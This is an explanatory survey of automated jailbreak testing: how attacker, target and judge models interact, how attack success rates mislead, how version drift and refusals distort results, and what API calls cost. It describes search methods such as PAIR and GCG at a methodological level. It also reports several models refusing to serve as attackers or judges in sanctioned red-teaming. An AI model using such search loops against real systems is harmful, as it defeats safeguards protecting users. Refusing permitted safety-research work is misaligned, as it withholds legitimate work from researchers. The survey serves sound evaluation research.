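# How jailbreak research depends on commercial language models: cost, reproducibility and version drift

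## How an automated jailbreak test uses language models

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that build chat systems on these models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for malware or help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers search for jailbreaks as part of red teaming, and a jailbreak test measures how many requests the model answers out of a set that it should refuse.

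People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, which introduced an open benchmark of that name, say that researchers later turned to automation because this took so much time. Reading the answers is also slow, and Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that most studies use a classifier to judge them because human annotators are expensive. Tests are now far too large to do by hand. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PANDAGUARD*, combined 19 attack methods with 49 models and used about 3 billion tokens. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends repeating the tests, especially after a structural change to the application being tested.

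In an automated jailbreak test, one language model writes the test prompts, another answers them, and one or two more score the answers. Some of these are commercial models, whose developers sell access but don't release the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Chao and colleagues list "evolving proprietary APIs", withheld prompts and closed code among the reasons why nobody can reproduce many published results. How much this reliance on commercial models matters depends on which job the commercial model does.

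### One request through the loop

Take one test request and call it G. Its content is irrelevant here, as long as the model under test ought to refuse it. In a search of the kind that PAIR uses (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, a method from 2023 that several benchmarks include), G goes through these steps:

1. The attacker model receives G and writes a first test prompt, P1.
2. The target model, whose safeguards are the object of the test, receives P1 and returns an answer. Suppose it refuses.
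3. The in-loop judge compares the answer with G and gives it a score, say 1 out of 10.
4. The attacker model receives the answer and the score and writes a revised prompt, P2, which goes to the target. This continues until a score reaches the threshold or the query budget, the number of tries allowed per request, runs out.
5. The final judge looks at G and at the answer that came out of the search, and labels it a success or a failure.

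The test is meant to measure only the target model, but the properties of the other models also affect the result. The same model can judge answers both during the search and in the final count. This is convenient but a little risky, because an answer it wrongly judges a success both stops the search and is counted. For this reason, Chao and colleagues forbid attacks submitted to their benchmark from using its final judge. The final judge can also be a person, or a rule that looks for stock phrases of refusal, instead of a language model.

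### What the attack success rate counts

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, or ASR. For n requests G₁ to Gₙ and a budget of K tries each,

ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxₖ J(T(Pᵢₖ), Gᵢ), with i from 1 to n and k from 1 to K.

Here Pᵢₖ is the k-th prompt that the attacker A produces for request Gᵢ, T(P) is the target's answer to a prompt, and J is the final judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The maximum is 1 if any of the K tries succeeds. Some pipelines send the final judge only the answer with the best in-loop score, which gives the same or a lower figure.

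Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that, despite its name, an attack success rate (ASR) normally measures the share of goals reached and is a poor guide to the share of attacks that worked. Usage varies, however, and *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes ASR as a proportion of attempts. The two measures can differ widely. If 100 requests are tried ten times each, and 60 tries succeed across 40 of the requests, the rate is 6% per attempt but 40% per request.

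The formula's five inputs are the attacker, target, judge, budget and requests. To learn about the target, a reader must know the other four.

The success rate of an automated attack depends heavily on the target model. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR against several targets with the same settings and the same attacker model, the open-weight Mixtral. It succeeded on 69% of requests against Vicuna and none against Llama-2, both open-weight models, and on 71% and 34% against OpenAI's commercial GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because the attacker, budget, requests and judge were fixed, a reasonable first interpretation is that the differences come from the targets' safeguards. Shen and colleagues instead fixed the attacker to compare attack methods. They gave every method that needed a helper model the same small one, Llama-3.1-8B, so that no method would look better merely because its inventors had used a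 stronger model. A more capable attacker might rank the methods differently.

The judge can reverse a ranking without any change in the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study in which a rule-based judge gave 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two commercial models from Anthropic, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Their derivation explains how such things happen. If α is the true success rate for single tries, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes, then

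expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

In their example, two targets have the same α of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But its errors lean in different directions on the two targets, so the expected ASR is 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. Equal overall accuracy therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison between targets.

Differences in the number of tries allowed per request do the most damage to comparisons between papers. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported an ASR of 0.89 for its own method on Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for an older rival, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). The new method could succeed with any of 392 answers per request, while GCG had only one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%, chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures don't measure the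 same thing. The same team then took 160 plain requests from another study, with no jailbreak added, and put each to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a setting that makes answers vary a lot. The ASR was 0.83. The original study had reported 0.31 for one try per request and 0.88 for its best jailbreak. The judges were not identical, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not exactly comparable, but a sophisticated method has not shown much if it only slightly outperforms repeating the plain request.

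More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong, as Beyer and colleagues warn. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as successful jailbreaks, and its errors are independent. With 50 tries per request, it would record a successful jailbreak for about 40% of requests even if the target never gave a harmful answer.

The success rate also depends on which requests are tested. On GPT-3.5, PAIR succeeded with 89% of the requests that Chao and colleagues had taken from an older dataset, AdvBench, and with 65% of those they had written themselves. Some requests are poor tests because answering them would not clearly break the provider's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten "political activities" items in the set of 160 had an answer that would clearly break OpenAI's policy. The sets are also small, which makes the measured rates imprecise. Beyer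 and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests give a 95% interval of about 42% to 58% for the underlying rate, even if the judge makes no errors.

### What happens when one model replaces another

Replacing the attacker model changes the prompts and everything that follows from them. Replacing the target changes the answers to the first prompts and, in a feedback search, the later prompts too, because the attacker writes them in response to those answers. A new in-loop judge also changes the later prompts, because its scores steer the search.

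Unlike the other models, the final judge can be replaced without rerunning the attack. It decides which answers count as successful jailbreaks and does not affect the earlier steps, so researchers can use a new judge on stored answers years later. They need detailed records to do this. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the logs they had were not enough for a reanalysis.

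How often a test calls each model depends on the test's design. The table lists the calls for a single request, where K is the query budget.

| Design | Attacker | Target | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass rewriting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated sampling | 0 or 1 | K | up to K |
| Feedback-driven search | up to K | up to K | up to K, plus the final verdict |

In single-pass rewriting, the attacker rewords the request once and gets no feedback on the result. Repeated sampling sends the target the same prompt many times and relies on chance variation in the answers. Feedback-driven search, the loop described above, makes the heaviest use of all the models together. For PAIR, Beyer and colleagues count up to 60 calls per request to each of the attacker, target and judge. Chao and colleagues ran it as 30 parallel searches of up to three rounds, which allows 90. The average was 34 queries for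 Vicuna and 88 for Llama-2, which PAIR never broke. A search that stops at its first success is short on weak targets but uses nearly all its allowed calls on strong ones, and commercial providers charge for each call.

Unlike the other three, GCG has no attacker model. It computes its prompts from the target's internal gradients, using 256,000 forward passes per request by default. Computing gradients requires access to the target's weights, so Chao and colleagues could test GCG on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only by reusing the prompts it had generated on Vicuna.

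### APIs, weights and model names

A researcher's program can use a commercial model only through an API (application programming interface), which lets it send text to the company's servers and receive the answer. An open-weight model is one that anyone with the hardware can download, store and run. The same company can offer both kinds. OpenAI's *All models* lists open-weight models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence alongside models that the company offers only through its API.

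Many researchers lack the hardware to run large open-weight models, so they pay a hosting company to do it. The test program uses a hosted model just as it would a commercial one, and the host controls the software around the model. Chao and colleagues noticed that Vicuna behaved slightly differently on the host Together AI than on their own machines, which changed the attack success rate by at most 1 to 3 percentage points. If a host closes, though, the researcher can run the same weights elsewhere.

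Researchers can identify a commercial model only by the name they use in their program. A snapshot is a dated version that the provider offers under a fixed name. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user's list shows `gpt-4` pointing to the snapshot `gpt-4-0613`. Some aliases change often. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records new models behind `chat-latest` on October 7 and November 24. The form of a name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the undated short names of the company's older models are aliases, but from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards an undated name is a fixed snapshot.

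Even a model snapshot does not keep the whole system constant. Anthropic promises not to change a snapshot's weights but reserves the right to change the systems around them, including its safety classifiers. Such changes matter little to most customers, but in a jailbreak test a safety classifier may determine whether the request succeeds.

Another setting, sampling temperature, controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero the model always takes the most probable token, so answers to the same prompt should be the same; at higher values they vary. Chao and colleagues set their targets' temperature to zero to make their results reproducible. Beyer and colleagues object that deployed chatbots do not run at zero, so a target can look safer in the test than it is in use. Researchers can no longer choose the temperature for some recent commercial models. GPT-6 Astra, which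 OpenAI released in September 2026, does not support a custom temperature. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes calls on to many providers.

### Three senses of repeatability

People who call a jailbreak result repeatable may mean any of three things.

Reproducibility may mean that the same team can repeat a run with the same code, models and settings and get the same figure. This nearly works on local hardware, where, according to Chao and colleagues, the only remaining randomness comes from the graphics processors and is usually negligible. It is harder with GPT-4 as judge, because that model can return different outputs even with a fixed random seed. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* goes further and calls attack success rate (ASR)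 specific to a session.

To reproduce a paper's result, another team has to work from what the first team published, and small omissions can prevent this. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B in several setups that a competent researcher might choose, all with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system prompt lowered it to 47%. Anyone can download Llama-3.1-8B, so open weights alone do not make a result reproducible. With a commercial model, the other team also has limited time, because nobody can call the model after it is retired. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, barring safety or compliance concerns.

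Researchers who compare results over time want to know whether a change in ASR reflects a change in safeguards. A script that calls a model by an alias may give a different figure months later, with nothing in the code to show that the model behind the alias has changed. Stored prompts can also stop working. In the main results of Chao and colleagues, GCG's stored prompts worked on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5. When the team tried the prompts again on OpenAI's models in June 2024, after publishing them, the rate was about 5%, and the team suspected safety patches. OpenAI may have improved its safeguards in general, or only against these particular prompts. An adaptive attack, which writes new prompts for each target, could help distinguish these explanations if the attacker model and the in-loop judge are still available and unchanged.

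## Which models published pipelines call, and why

Liang, Chan and colleagues (2025) say in *KDA* that many jailbreak frameworks use commercial models such as GPT-4 to write and reword their test prompts. They justify their own open-weight attacker model by arguing that this reliance raises costs and makes results harder to reproduce once the model versions change.

Their own comparison of methods supports a weaker claim. Of the 28 earlier methods they list, seven need a commercial model to produce prompts. The comparison leaves out the models that judge the answers. It lists PAIR and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a branching search that extends PAIR) as not needing a commercial model, although researchers have run both with GPT-4 scoring the answers. A pipeline can use an open-weight attacker and still depend on OpenAI for every score, so the claim needs checking separately for each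 role a model plays.

### Commercial models as judges

*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nearly 90 papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and sorted them by how they judged models' answers. The most common method was to use a commercial chat model, which 37 papers did. Another 25 searched the answers for stock refusal phrases, 22 used human annotators, eleven used an open text classifier, eight used an open-weight chat model, and three used a company's content-moderation service. Some papers are counted under more than one method.

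The share is higher in a more recent collection. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns jailbreak papers into working code, and in *Jailbreak Foundry* they list the final judge for each of 30 attacks. The judge is a GPT model for 25 of them: GPT-4 for twelve, GPT-4o for ten, GPT-4o-mini for two and GPT-4 Turbo for one. Two attacks have an open-weight Llama judge. The remaining three papers had used human judges, whom Fang and colleagues replaced with GPT-4o, so 28 of the 30 reproductions relied on an OpenAI model for the verdict.

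Four of the papers contribute two attacks each, but counting by paper gives nearly the same proportion, 21 of 26. How the papers were selected matters more. Fang and colleagues included only papers with results on two common request sets, and they left out attacks that need access to a model's internals, such as GCG. Researchers who develop those attacks already work with downloaded weights, so they may well use downloaded judges more often.

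The same list gives a GPT model as the target for 29 of the 30 attacks, but this is weak evidence about the field because Fang and colleagues deliberately chose the most recent GPT model when a paper reported several targets. Nearly every paper reported a GPT result, but the list doesn't show how many other models each paper tested.

Newer papers also use commercial models. *TRAP* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini as its main judge and checks it against GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 5 and three human annotators. *JailMeter* (2026), a judging framework that splits each verdict among several model calls, also runs on GPT-4o-mini.

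### Ten pipelines, role by role

Few surveys cover the models that pipelines use in roles other than judge. Four papers name the models in most or all of these roles. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023; revised July 2024) introduced PAIR. *AutoRed* (2025) produces test prompts in bulk. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) and *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) test targets over multi-turn conversations. The table lists these four alongside KDA and five other methods. For DeepInception, TAP and FlipAttack, it gives the one target that Fang and colleagues selected.

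| Pipeline | Attacker | In-loop judge | Final judge | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 2023 | none | none | refusal-phrase rule | open-weight | Chao and colleagues |
| PAIR, 2023, revised 2024 | Mixtral | Llama Guard | Llama Guard | 2 open-weight, 5 commercial | Chao and colleagues |
| DeepInception, 2023 | none (fixed template) | none | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Fang and colleagues |
| GPTFuzzer, 2023 | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 Turbo | RoBERTa classifier | RoBERTa classifier | open-weight and commercial | Liang and colleagues; Ran and colleagues |
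| TAP, 2023 | open-weight | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Liang and colleagues; Fang and colleagues |
| FlipAttack, 2024 | none | none | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Fang and colleagues |
| KDA, 2025 | fine-tuned Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-13B classifier | Llama-2-13B classifier | 7 open-weight, 3 commercial | Liang and colleagues |
| AutoRed, 2025 | Mistral Large 2 | verifier that scores prompts | Llama Guard 2 | 6 open-weight, 2 commercial | *AutoRed* |
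| ADVERSA, 2026 | fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B | none | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 | the same three | Owiredu-Ashley |
| ATTCK-R, 2026 | Qwen-3 | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-20B | 8 open-weight, GPT-5.5 | Rahman and colleagues |

Of the ten methods, only GPTFuzzer uses a commercial model as the attacker. Six use open-weight attackers, including Mistral Large 2, whose developer sells access but also publishes the weights. The other three have no attacker model. Four of the ten use a commercial model as the final judge, and nine test at least one commercial target. These methods have well-documented model roles and are not a random sample, so the proportions are not reliable estimates for the field. They do agree with the larger counts, in which commercial models are common as targets and judges and much less common as attackers.

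For the PAIR row, sources differ on which model judges the answers. The revised PAIR paper uses Llama Guard, an open-weight model from Meta that flags unsafe content. Fang and colleagues list GPT-4 as the judge, and *TRAP* also describes GPT-4 as PAIR's native judge. "PAIR" therefore refers to at least two pipelines, one with a commercial judge and one without, and readers cannot tell which one ran from a results table that gives only the method's name.

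Some pipelines use commercial models to help train the attacker. KDA's attacker is a downloadable model, but Liang and colleagues trained it on 800 prompts, of which GPT-4o wrote 200. They selected the other 600 because each had succeeded against one of four targets, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Owiredu-Ashley also used GPT-4o-mini to write part of the training data for ADVERSA's attacker. Anyone with a copy of such an attacker can keep using it after OpenAI withdraws the models that helped to train it, but could no longer recreate its training data in the same way.

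Fang and colleagues use commercial models at an even earlier stage. Gemini 3 Pro plans the code for each attack, Claude 4.5 Sonnet writes it and GPT-5.1 Codex checks it. This dependence is fairly harmless, because researchers can read and run the finished code without these models.

### Reasons for calling commercial models

The research question largely determines the target model. Someone who wants to know how well GPT-5.5 refuses has to test GPT-5.5. Rahman and colleagues added it to their eight open-weight targets to see whether their findings carried over to a leading commercial system. The attacker and the judge are instruments, so researchers can choose which models to use for them.

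One reason to choose a strong language model as attacker is that it writes fluently. GCG's prompts contain nonsensical-looking strings, and a simple filter can catch them by their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Liang and colleagues cite values of 400 to 1,600 for such prompts, compared with less than 60 for coherent text. A language model can reword a request fluently, and GPTFuzzer uses GPT models for this. But fluent writing no longer requires a commercial model. KDA's 13-billion-parameter attacker did about as well as GPTFuzzer when it imitated GPTFuzzer's style.

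Pipelines also need answers that a program can read. PAIR's attacker must return each new prompt in JSON, a structured text format, along with an assessment of whether it improves on the last one. Chao and colleagues note in the PAIR paper that OpenAI and other companies offer a mode that guarantees valid JSON. Formatting errors can spoil a run. Rahman and colleagues discarded 21 of the 300 conversations they had sampled to check their judge, because the models had broken the expected format. Commercial models make such errors too. In ADVERSA, Gemini cut off its answer in two of about 336 judge calls, though the program could still recover the scores.

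Teams may also call hosted models because they lack the hardware to run their own. ADVERSA's 70-billion-parameter attacker ran on four H200 graphics processors with 140 gigabytes of memory each, which few university groups have to spare. Chao and colleagues designed JailbreakBench so that a team could run everything through cloud services, without its own graphics processors. But open-weight models are also available through cloud services, so a team without the hardware does not have to choose a commercial judge.

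In the PAIR paper, Chao and colleagues say that public APIs reduce costs and ensure reproducibility. They also say they chose Llama Guard as judge, even though GPT-4 agreed with human annotators more often, because an open model makes their experiments completely reproducible. An open judge does make the judging reproducible, but not the whole experiment, since five of the seven targets are commercial models.

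In the early papers, the main alternatives to commercial models as judges were people and phrase-matching. Ran and colleagues attribute the popularity of commercial chat models to lower labour costs than human judging and better accuracy than phrase-matching. The drawbacks they list are fees, differences between researchers' judge prompts, and updates that can change a judge's performance. The *JailMeter* team chose a small commercial model, GPT-4o-mini. Each verdict takes at least five API calls, and GPT-4o would have cost about 17 times as much for what the team considered a marginal improvement.

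Once a judge is in common use, researchers have a reason to keep it, because a new judge would make their results hard to compare with earlier ones. Fang and colleagues chose GPT-4o to judge all 30 attacks in their standardised comparison because it was the most common automated judge in the 2025 papers they had reproduced. *TRAP* keeps GPT-4 and the published scoring instructions for the native judges of PAIR, TAP and FlipAttack. This is sensible for each paper alone, but across many papers it ties the field to a few OpenAI models long after better or more durable judges exist. Rahman and colleagues instead tested three candidates on human-labelled conversations and chose GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, over GPT-4o-mini.

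### Models that refuse to take part

The same training that makes a model refuse harmful requests can make it refuse to help with a jailbreak test. Owiredu-Ashley reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of attack-generation requests in preliminary experiments, which is why he trained his own attacker. He doesn't say how many requests he made or which snapshot of GPT-4 he used, so the figure is only a rough indication.

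Open-weight models can be just as unhelpful in the attacker role. Rahman and colleagues found that most of the instruction-tuned models they tried refused it, even when told that the task was red teaming. Only Qwen-3 models complied consistently across the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. With Llama-3.3-70B as attacker, the team got usable attack prompts for 16%, 21% and 17% of the requests against three targets, and most of those prompts were weak.

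That is close to GPT-4's result in ADVERSA, but Rahman and colleagues counted a request as incomplete if the attacker refused or the conversation broke off, whereas Owiredu-Ashley counted only refusals. The instructions and requests differed too. The two papers give good reason to think that refusal is common among safety-trained models of both kinds, but they can't show which kind refuses more.

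Whether a model refuses also depends on the specific task. GPTFuzzer gets usable rewordings from GPT models, and PAIR runs with Mixtral. A model that does badly in one pipeline may still work in another.

Judges refuse as well, even though they only have to assess existing answers. When Chao and colleagues selected a judge for JailbreakBench, Llama-3-70B often refused when given the judging instructions written for GPT-4, so they wrote new ones. Llama-3-8B often refused even with the new instructions, and they dropped it. A researcher who replaces a commercial judge with an open-weight one may therefore have to change the instructions too, and any difference in the results could then come from either change.

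Few models comply when asked to act as attackers, and Rahman and colleagues call this shortage the most serious limit on how far their findings generalise. Their results cover Qwen-3 attackers of three sizes, and a stronger or differently trained attacker might do better. They add that researchers could remove a model's refusals by further training, but should do so only in controlled settings with restricted access.

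### How a refusal can pass for a safe target

A refusing attacker lowers the attack success rate even if the target's safeguards are poor. Let r be the share of requests for which the attacker refuses to write a prompt, and s the share of real attacks to which the target gives in. If the attacker's refusals are unrelated to how hard the requests are for the target, and each request gets one try, then

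measured ASR = (1 − r) · s.

If a weak target has s = 0.5, the measured ASR would be 50% with an attacker that always complies, but only 7.5% with one that refuses 85% of the time, which would make the target look well defended.

More tries help only if the refusals are random. With ten independent tries per request, the refusing attacker would reach an ASR of 54%, compared with 99.9% for the compliant one. If it always refuses the same 85% of requests, its ASR can't exceed 15%, however many tries it gets.

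The final figure doesn't show whether the attacker model refused to write an attack. If the program passes that refusal to the target as a test prompt, the target gives a harmless reply to the apology, and the judge correctly marks it as a failed jailbreak. Rahman and colleagues describe a case that is harder to notice, in which the attacker keeps sending well-formed messages that contain no attack. A check for missing or badly formatted prompts would not catch this.

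A judge model that refuses to rate an answer can also make the target look safer than it is. In *TRAP*, the native judges of PAIR, TAP and FlipAttack assign the lowest rating when the program cannot read their verdict. A refusal to judge would therefore count in the target's favour, even if the target had fully complied with the test request. Ran and colleagues' toolkit deals with this by reporting coverage, the share of answers for which a judge returned a usable verdict, alongside the success rate.

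When the attacker refuses, ADVERSA similarly records the refusal, skips the call to the target and moves on to the next round. Even the attacker that Owiredu-Ashley had trained for the purpose refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. He suggests that the wording of Gemini's refusals may have triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training. If he is right, the number of attacks lost depends on the target, which makes comparisons between targets less reliable even when they all face the same attacker.

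The effect in his experiment was probably small. He writes that Gemini lost three of its ten possible attack turns, but his reported average conversation length implies 41 rounds across the five Gemini conversations, so the loss was about 7%. The experiment was too small to rank the three targets anyway, because it ran only one conversation for each pairing of request and target.

Leaving refused requests out of the calculation only partly solves the problem. An attacker model is likely to refuse the most blatant requests, so the success rate on the rest may not hold for the whole set. Readers need to know both the share of requests for which the attacker produced a real attack and the success rate among those attacks.

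### Permission to test

A company can also stop a test by closing the researcher's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that AI companies' terms of service, and how they enforce them, discourage good-faith safety research because researchers fear lawsuits or suspension. They asked developers to promise protection from both. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute because they admit too narrow a group and are not independent of the company's interests. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same people, renewed the call for legal protection and proposed standard flaw reports, along with disclosure programmes modelled on the rewards that software companies pay for security bugs.

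The risk is greatest for a team that uses one company's models in several roles. If a team tests GPT-5.5 with GPT-4o as the judge and OpenAI suspends its account, the team loses access to both models and can't score the answers it has already collected. With an open-weight judge, it could still score them.

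## What the model calls cost

A team that has permission to test a commercial model still has to pay for the calls. Providers charge per token, with one price for the text they receive (input) and a higher one for the text the model writes (output). The bill for a test is a sum over the roles r, which are the attacker, the target and the judges:

cost = Σᵣ Nᵣ · (Iᵣ · pᵣ + Oᵣ · qᵣ).

Nᵣ is the number of calls in a role, Iᵣ and Oᵣ are the average input and output tokens per call, and pᵣ and qᵣ are the prices per input and output token. A role that runs on the team's own hardware has no API price, but it uses graphics processors (GPUs) that someone has to buy or rent.

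### A worked example

A PAIR-style test that runs 30 parallel searches of up to three rounds for each of 100 test requests makes at most 100 × 30 × 3 = 9,000 calls to the attacker model. If each call has 1,500 input tokens (the instructions, the request and the earlier exchange) at $2 per million and 300 output tokens at $10 per million, it costs $0.003 for input and $0.003 for output. The attacker calls then cost at most 9,000 × $0.006 = $54 per run. A study with ten targets and five repetitions makes fifty such runs, so its attacker calls can cost up to $2,700.

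Calls to the target and the judge cost extra. JailbreakBench (Chao et al.) includes a sample PAIR record with 30 queries, 3,564 prompt tokens and 3,729 response tokens, or about 120 tokens in each direction per query. At the same prices, 9,000 target calls of that size would cost $13. With 1,000-token responses, they would cost $92, more than the attacker calls. Judging all 9,000 responses, with 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens per call, would add $22.50.

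These costs scale with the price of the model. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) lists API prices per million tokens of $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output with MiniMax-M2.7, and $5 and $25 with Claude Opus 4.6. The 9,000 attacker calls would cost about $7 with MiniMax-M2.7 and $135 with Claude Opus 4.6.

A much more expensive attacker model can perform only slightly better. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) tested how well four models could infer private facts about users from records of AI agents' actions, using the same 4,000 items for each model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $46 and succeeded 26.3% of the time. GPT-5.5 cost $1,080, 23 times as much, and succeeded 27.8% of the time. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest success rate, 28.3%, and cost $155. This was a privacy test, and the attacker's capability may matter more in a jailbreak search.

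Providers also discount input that they have recently processed and cached. In May 2026, cached input cost a tenth of the normal price for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, according to *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026). Feedback-driven searches cost less as a result, because the attacker rereads the same instructions and history in every round. If 80% of the attacker's input came from the cache, the $54 would fall to about $35, ignoring Anthropic's surcharge for storing the text.

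### What early stopping saves

The $54 is a ceiling, since a search can stop at its first success. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the expected number of tries under a budget of K is

(1 − (1 − p)ᴷ) / p.

For K = 90 this gives about 20 tries when p is 5%, but 86 when p is 0.1%.

In JailbreakBench, PAIR averages 34 queries on Vicuna and 88 on Llama-2. With one attacker call per query, 100 requests would cost $20.40 on Vicuna and $52.80 on Llama-2. Early stopping therefore saves 62% of the maximum cost on Vicuna, the weaker target, but only 2% on Llama-2.

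Parallel searches limit the saving. In the sample record, the fifth query succeeded, but the query count is 30, which equals one round of 30 searches. The program apparently sent the whole round before it could act on the success.

The Vicuna average of 34 queries also looks too low for the number of failures. PAIR failed on 31% of the requests. If each of those had used all 90 queries, they would account for 28 of the 34, leaving only about nine queries for each success. Either the average counts queries only up to the first success, or the in-loop judge stopped some searches at answers that the final judge rejected, saving money but giving up the remaining tries.

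Sometimes "average queries" also seems to mean total queries divided by successes. For Llama-2 with an added perplexity filter, the JailbreakBench leaderboard lists an average of 2,205 queries for PAIR, far above the 90 allowed per request. It lists 12.8 million for GCG, 50 times the 256,000 that GCG uses on one request. Entering these averages in the cost formula as queries per request would overestimate the bill many times over.

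### What published accounts include

Three recent papers include a table of their API costs. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites an attack program after seeing how well the last version did. The agent ran once against four moderately defended targets and once against two strongly defended ones. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tests six targets in multi-turn conversations, with seven requests each. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIMiner, which tests for prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, but PIMiner uses much the same loop of attacker, target and feedback.

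| Run | Source | Attacker side | Targets | Judges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRISE, moderate targets | Gautam and colleagues | $0.76 | $18.30 | $22.01 | $41.07 |
| AutoRISE, strong targets | Gautam and colleagues | $2.85 | $17.90 | $54.04 | $74.78 |
| AMT-X, 42 attacks | Shen, Toyoda and Leung | $0.86 | $1.95 | no entry | $2.80 |
| PIMiner, training phase | Wang and colleagues | about $127 | about $20 | no entry | about $147 |

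Judging was the largest cost in both AutoRISE runs, at 54% and 72% of the total. Three commercial or hosted judges read every prompt and answer in full, so they processed about 10 million of the first run's 14 million tokens. Judges can also account for most of the calls. In Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method for producing varied test prompts, each loop makes two calls to the model that rewrites prompts, one to the target and four to the judge, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025).

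AMT-X's total works out to $0.067 per attack, with 31% for the attacker and the rest for the targets, but it excludes judging. A jury of three open-weight models scores the answers and by default debates for two rounds, which takes at least seven model calls per scored answer. If judging took the same share of the cost as in AutoRISE, an attack would cost $0.14 to $0.24, though AMT-X's judges are probably cheaper to run. The $0.067 also comes from the system's most successful run, in which successful attacks averaged fewer than three turns. The single failed attack lasted 15 turns, and stronger targets would produce more long failures.

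*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* also excludes judge calls from its totals. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026), a study of research agents, prices all recorded tokens at one DeepSeek tariff, which makes its conditions easy to compare, but it omits the fees for its GPT-5.5 judge. Judging was the largest cost in the one jailbreak account above that priced it, so a total without judging may be less than half the real bill.

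AutoRISE's total is also incomplete. Its table leaves out the coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, which read the results and edited the program over 36 cycles in one run and 150 in the other. The listed amounts are estimates because Gautam and colleagues assumed four characters per token and used GPT-4o's prices for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which they had as research versions without a public price. By May 2026, GPT-5.4 had public prices of $2.50 and $15 per million tokens.

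Their table also shows that a cycle cost less against the strong targets ($0.50) than against the moderate ones ($1.14), because refusals are shorter than compliant answers. But attacks on the strong targets succeeded so rarely that each success cost $0.29, compared with $0.07 for the moderate targets.

PIMiner's figures are also estimates. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.7, accounts for about $115, two helper roles for another $12, and the targets for about $20. Wang and colleagues ran the attacker and helpers through a Claude Code subscription, so they put their out-of-pocket cost at about $20, not counting the subscription. A team without one would pay the full $147. The $115 also depends on caching. At Opus 4.6's list price, the attacker's 78 million input and 1.6 million output tokens would cost $430 without a cache. Wang and colleagues estimate that 80% of the input came from the cache,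 which would lower the cost to about $149. At those prices, about 90% of the input would have to be cached for the cost to be $115.

Attack papers often compare costs using only one component. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) prices only the model that writes the final prompts. It acknowledges that a full comparison would have to price every component on the attacker's side, and that the records of the rival methods don't allow this.

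### API fees and GPU-hours

Using open-weight models avoids API fees, but hosting them still costs money. *AgenticRed* (2026), which searches for better attack system designs, reports $500 to $1,000 for one search run. Only about $10 of that, or 1% to 2%, went on calls to GPT-5, so replacing GPT-5 with an open-weight model would save little. The rest was the estimated cost of hosting an open-weight attacker, target and judge on three GPUs for five days. The team calls this an upper bound, because several users could share the hosted models.

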